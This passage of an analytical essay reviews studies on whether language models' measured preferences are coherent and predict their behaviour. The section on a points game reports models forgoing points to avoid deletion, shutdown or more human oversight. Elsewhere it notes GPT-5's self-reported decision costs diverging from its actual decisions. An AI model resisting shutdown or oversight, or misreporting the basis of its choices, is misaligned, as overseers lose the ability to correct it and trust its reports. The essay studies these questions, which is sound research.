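These differences explain why the levels of incoherence look so far apart, but they only partly explain why the trends do. Of Wang's 20 models, Llama 3.1 8B scores lowest on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-5.4 ties for highest, yet Llama's curves in the ladder study fell slightly less often than GPT-5.4's. Someone could investigate this by counting the cycles in the ladder study's existing answers to see whether GPT-5.4 has fewer than Llama. This is possible because the answers include the models' direct comparisons between steps as well as their comparisons with other statements. None of the four studies covers the more capable models that developers have released since.

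## Do the measured preferences guide what models do?

Suppose the park assistant ranks every design without a cycle and puts the quietest park first. The council then asks it to draft a plan, and the plan has a skate park in the middle. The assistant's answers were coherent, but they were no guide to what it would do. Several researchers have now compared the preferences that models express in one setting with their behaviour in another. Their results involve three different failures:

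| Failure | How the park assistant might show it |
|---|---|
| Contradiction among choices | It picks A over B, B over C, and C over A |
| Mismatch between stated and acted preferences | It reports that quiet matters most but drafts noisy parks |
| Sensitivity to framing | It picks A when the question mentions "residents" and B when the same question mentions "users" |

### Offering a model what it prefers

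In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models write better when a preferred outcome depends on it. They started with forced choices in four domains, three about saving lives, such as those of 60 giant pandas or 1,000 Buddhists, and one about government policies. For each of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, they fitted the same kind of noisy scale that Mazeika and colleagues used. The scales predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and at least 0.889 for every model and domain, so by this standard the preferences were very coherent.

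The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models, which couldn't see the promise, judged which entry was better.

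The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Other changes to the prompt made a clear difference:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
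| An added plea to make a great effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the judges could detect better work. The plea easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models weren't already doing their best on that prompt, but preferred outcomes didn't improve on it. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes made no reliable difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

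These results don't show a contradiction among choices. They don't straightforwardly show incoherent effort either. For an agent that maximises expected utility:

gain from extra effort = (increase in chance of winning × value of the outcome) − cost of the effort

Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the two outcomes are worth 20 and 5 units of utility more than nothing. The effort adds 2 units of expected utility for the preferred outcome and 0.5 for the other. If the effort itself lowers utility by 1 unit, the agent should try harder only for the preferred outcome. If it lowers utility by 0.1, the agent should try harder for both, and if it lowers utility by 3, for neither. An agent that produces work of equal quality for both outcomes could therefore have coherent preferences.

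But if effort were that small a drawback, the plea would have had little to improve. And effort would have to be an extremely large drawback for 1,000 human lives not to outweigh it, yet models offered that outcome wrote no better than when nothing was at stake. It seems more likely that they didn't believe the promise or didn't take it into account while writing.

The prompts may have encouraged the models to ignore what their work would lead to. They told the models not to mention the competition or the sponsor, and most told them to focus solely on the topic. Harmful outcomes still lowered the quality of the work under similar prompts, so models don't always ignore outcomes. However, Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The worse writing may be a milder form of refusal, so it may be weak evidence of how the models rank outcomes.

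### Preferences that carry over

The forum questions and work tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues are a different kind of test because the models had to start on whatever they chose. In another of their experiments, models chose between a task and a version twice as long, then did the one they picked. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors.

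The same researchers let models write about anything they liked, then wrote questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred answering these questions to answering any type of question people had asked. What the models wrote freely therefore predicted what they chose later, which is some evidence of a preference that carries over between settings, though both results might only reflect which text comes most easily to a model. This finding concerns which task a model picks, not how well the model does it, so it doesn't contradict the writing competitions. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues with a similar split, in which preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

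Measured preferences predicted behavior less well in games where a player's own gain conflicts with the group's. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They made separate estimates from 15 standard preference tests and from play in three games. The estimates from the tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others.

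An action can be a poor guide to a preference. A player that cares about preserving a shared fishery may still overfish because it looks only one round ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate short-sighted planning and random lapses alongside the preferences. A player that doesn't realise restraint is necessary is mistaken about the means but hasn't broken the means-end rule.

### Points against deletion

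Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked at whether models trade off points in a game against consequences for themselves. The model is told to maximise its points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also has a drawback, whose intensity ranges from 0 to 10. The drawbacks are less computing power, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown and deletion. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers tested eight models on all six versions, which makes 48 combinations, and collected 50 answers at each intensity.

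They classified the combinations using Cohen's d, which here compares a model's choices at low and high intensities and divides the difference by the typical spread. They also checked whether the choices changed in one direction throughout:

| Class | Cohen's d | Pattern of change | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Above 0.8 | One direction, smooth | 1 |
| Threshold | Above 0.5 | One direction, smooth or with a sudden switch | 4 |
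| Weak | Above 0.2 | Any | 17 |
| No trade-off | Everything else | Any | 26 |

The top three classes also required a statistically significant effect of intensity. Mikaelson and colleagues count only the five adaptive and threshold combinations as meaningful and conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

That conclusion is too strong, because "no trade-off" includes models that never change their answer. A model that always takes the 3 points, whatever the drawback, is following its instructions, and its choices fit a ranking that puts points above everything else on offer. Claude 4.1 Opus didn't respond to intensity in four of the six versions. But it gave up the 3 points as soon as there was any possibility of deletion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them up only at intensity 5 or higher, and both patterns are coherent.

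The "weak" class also includes some very large effects. When the drawback was restricted capabilities, GPT-4o's choices had a Cohen's d of 3.4, but the combination counts as weak because the change wasn't in one direction throughout. Chance alone could cause such a reversal. If a model's true rate of picking 3 fell by 10 percentage points with each step in intensity, the measured rate, with 50 answers per step, would still rise at least once in more than half of such experiments.

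A model's preferences would be contradictory if it reliably accepted a drawback at intensity 7 but refused the same drawback at intensity 4. Nearly half of the combinations had unstable patterns. Some of these may be contradictions, but the classification doesn't separate them from noise.

The game provides weaker evidence about a mismatch between words and actions, because nobody deletes a model that picks 3. The model's answers are closer to statements about what it would do, and Wang and colleagues class them as stated preferences. To test framing, the researchers added a sentence saying this was the final round. If models avoided deletion only to keep earning points, the sentence should have removed their reason to avoid it, but the changes in their choices didn't fit that explanation.

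### The costs behind a diagnosis

A more direct comparison of words and decisions comes from medicine. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models descriptions of patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or childhood illnesses. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. The researchers asked separately for the probability p that the patient was ill. The expected cost of each option is:

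- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed illness
- defer: cost of deferring

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4, and deferring 0.5. A model with these costs should rule out the illness when p is below 12.5 per cent, diagnose it when p is above 50 per cent, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from each model's probabilities and decisions to the costs that best explained them. They also asked the models what costs they were using. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs matched:

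| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs recovered from its decisions | Recovered costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Some decisions, such as 38.7 per cent of Llama's, don't match even the recovered costs. These mismatches could be contradictions, or they could come from considerations that three numbers can't capture. A high match isn't always impressive either, because some models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral explains that behaviour perfectly.

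The gap between the first two columns measures how much the preferences a model states differ from those it acts on. The researchers chose the recovered costs to fit the decisions, which gives those costs an advantage. This might explain much of Llama's 6.5-point gap, but it can hardly explain the 58-point gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

The last column shows the effect of framing. When the researchers added to each model's prompt a probability it had given in a separate conversation, the models deferred less, as if they now considered deferring worse. A model might reasonably treat the number as a second opinion about whether a patient is ill, but that shouldn't change how bad it is to miss the illness.

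The recovered costs still had some predictive value. The researchers told models which costs to use and predicted how much their decisions would improve if they complied. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. When the researchers supplied accurate probabilities instead, the correlation was −0.26, because the new information also changed the costs the models seemed to be using.

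### When the framing changes the choice

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had models divide money between themselves and another player. Most favoured an equal split. The researchers described this with a standard formula for a player who dislikes having more than the other:

utility = own money − β × (own money − other player's money)

With $100 to divide, keeping everything is worth 100 − 100β and an equal split is worth 50, so the player prefers the equal split if β is above 0.5. The estimates suggested a stronger dislike of inequality than people usually show in such experiments. But when the researchers masked the social context, the models shifted towards keeping more money.

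This shift is incoherent only if the two versions offer the same options. If the masking hid the fact that another person would receive the money, the models faced a different choice, because someone who shares with a stranger has no reason to share with an empty account. Directly changing a model's internal activity also made it keep more of the money, but that is closer to changing the agent than to rewording the question.

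Cook (2025), the version that the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City published in November 2025, also describes a simulated job search in which a model accepts a wage or waits for a better offer. Some of the models' decisions in the search may not fit any consistent set of preferences, which would mean that their choices contradict each other.

The same question about framing arises in shopping. According to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), describing a purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate at which models chose a premium product by 248 per cent. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36 per cent. The smaller effect is better evidence of incoherence, because a special occasion is a good reason to buy something nicer and the source of the money usually isn't.

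### Which of these failures are incoherent?

The answer depends on the account of instrumental rationality:

| Account | Contradiction among choices | Mismatch between stated and acted preferences | Sensitivity to framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-end rule | Only if it interferes with an end | If the agent intends the stated end but not a step it believes necessary | Only if it interferes with an end |
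| Axioms of decision theory | If the choices violate an axiom on the list | Not by itself | If the options are the same and the preferences conflict |
| Kim's local coherence | Within one decision problem | Within one decision problem | Not between separate problems |
| Limits on ends | As under the axioms | As under the axioms | Also if the agent cares about an arbitrary detail for its own sake |

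A mismatch between a model's report and its decisions doesn't violate the axioms, because they apply to preferences, and a report about preferences isn't a preference. GPT-5 could misreport its costs and still make coherent decisions. Its report would be inaccurate, and here we can check it against the decisions.

One defense of the models in the writing competitions is that an agent may rank outcomes that it has no reason to pursue in the task at hand. A translator might prefer saving pandas to saving cockroaches and still translate equally well for either cause, because she is trying to be faithful to the text. The means-end rule applies to ends that an agent intends, and answering "A" to a question about pandas doesn't commit a model to saving them. This defense would also explain why preferences seem to matter more when models choose tasks or advise on donations, since those decisions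 call for a ranking.

Functionalists, who identify preferences by their role in producing behaviour, might reply that a ranking is barely a preference if it affects only answers to forced choices. The competition also made the outcome depend on the quality of the work, so a model that had a preference about the outcome had at least some reason to write better.

The defence explains nothing if anyone can use it after the fact to excuse any mismatch between preferences and behaviour, much as redescribing the options can excuse any cycle of preferences. A researcher can avoid this by specifying beforehand where a preference should affect behaviour. If the council's assistant prefers quiet parks, it should plan quieter parks, but it needn't proofread the council's minutes any better when the reward is a quiet park.
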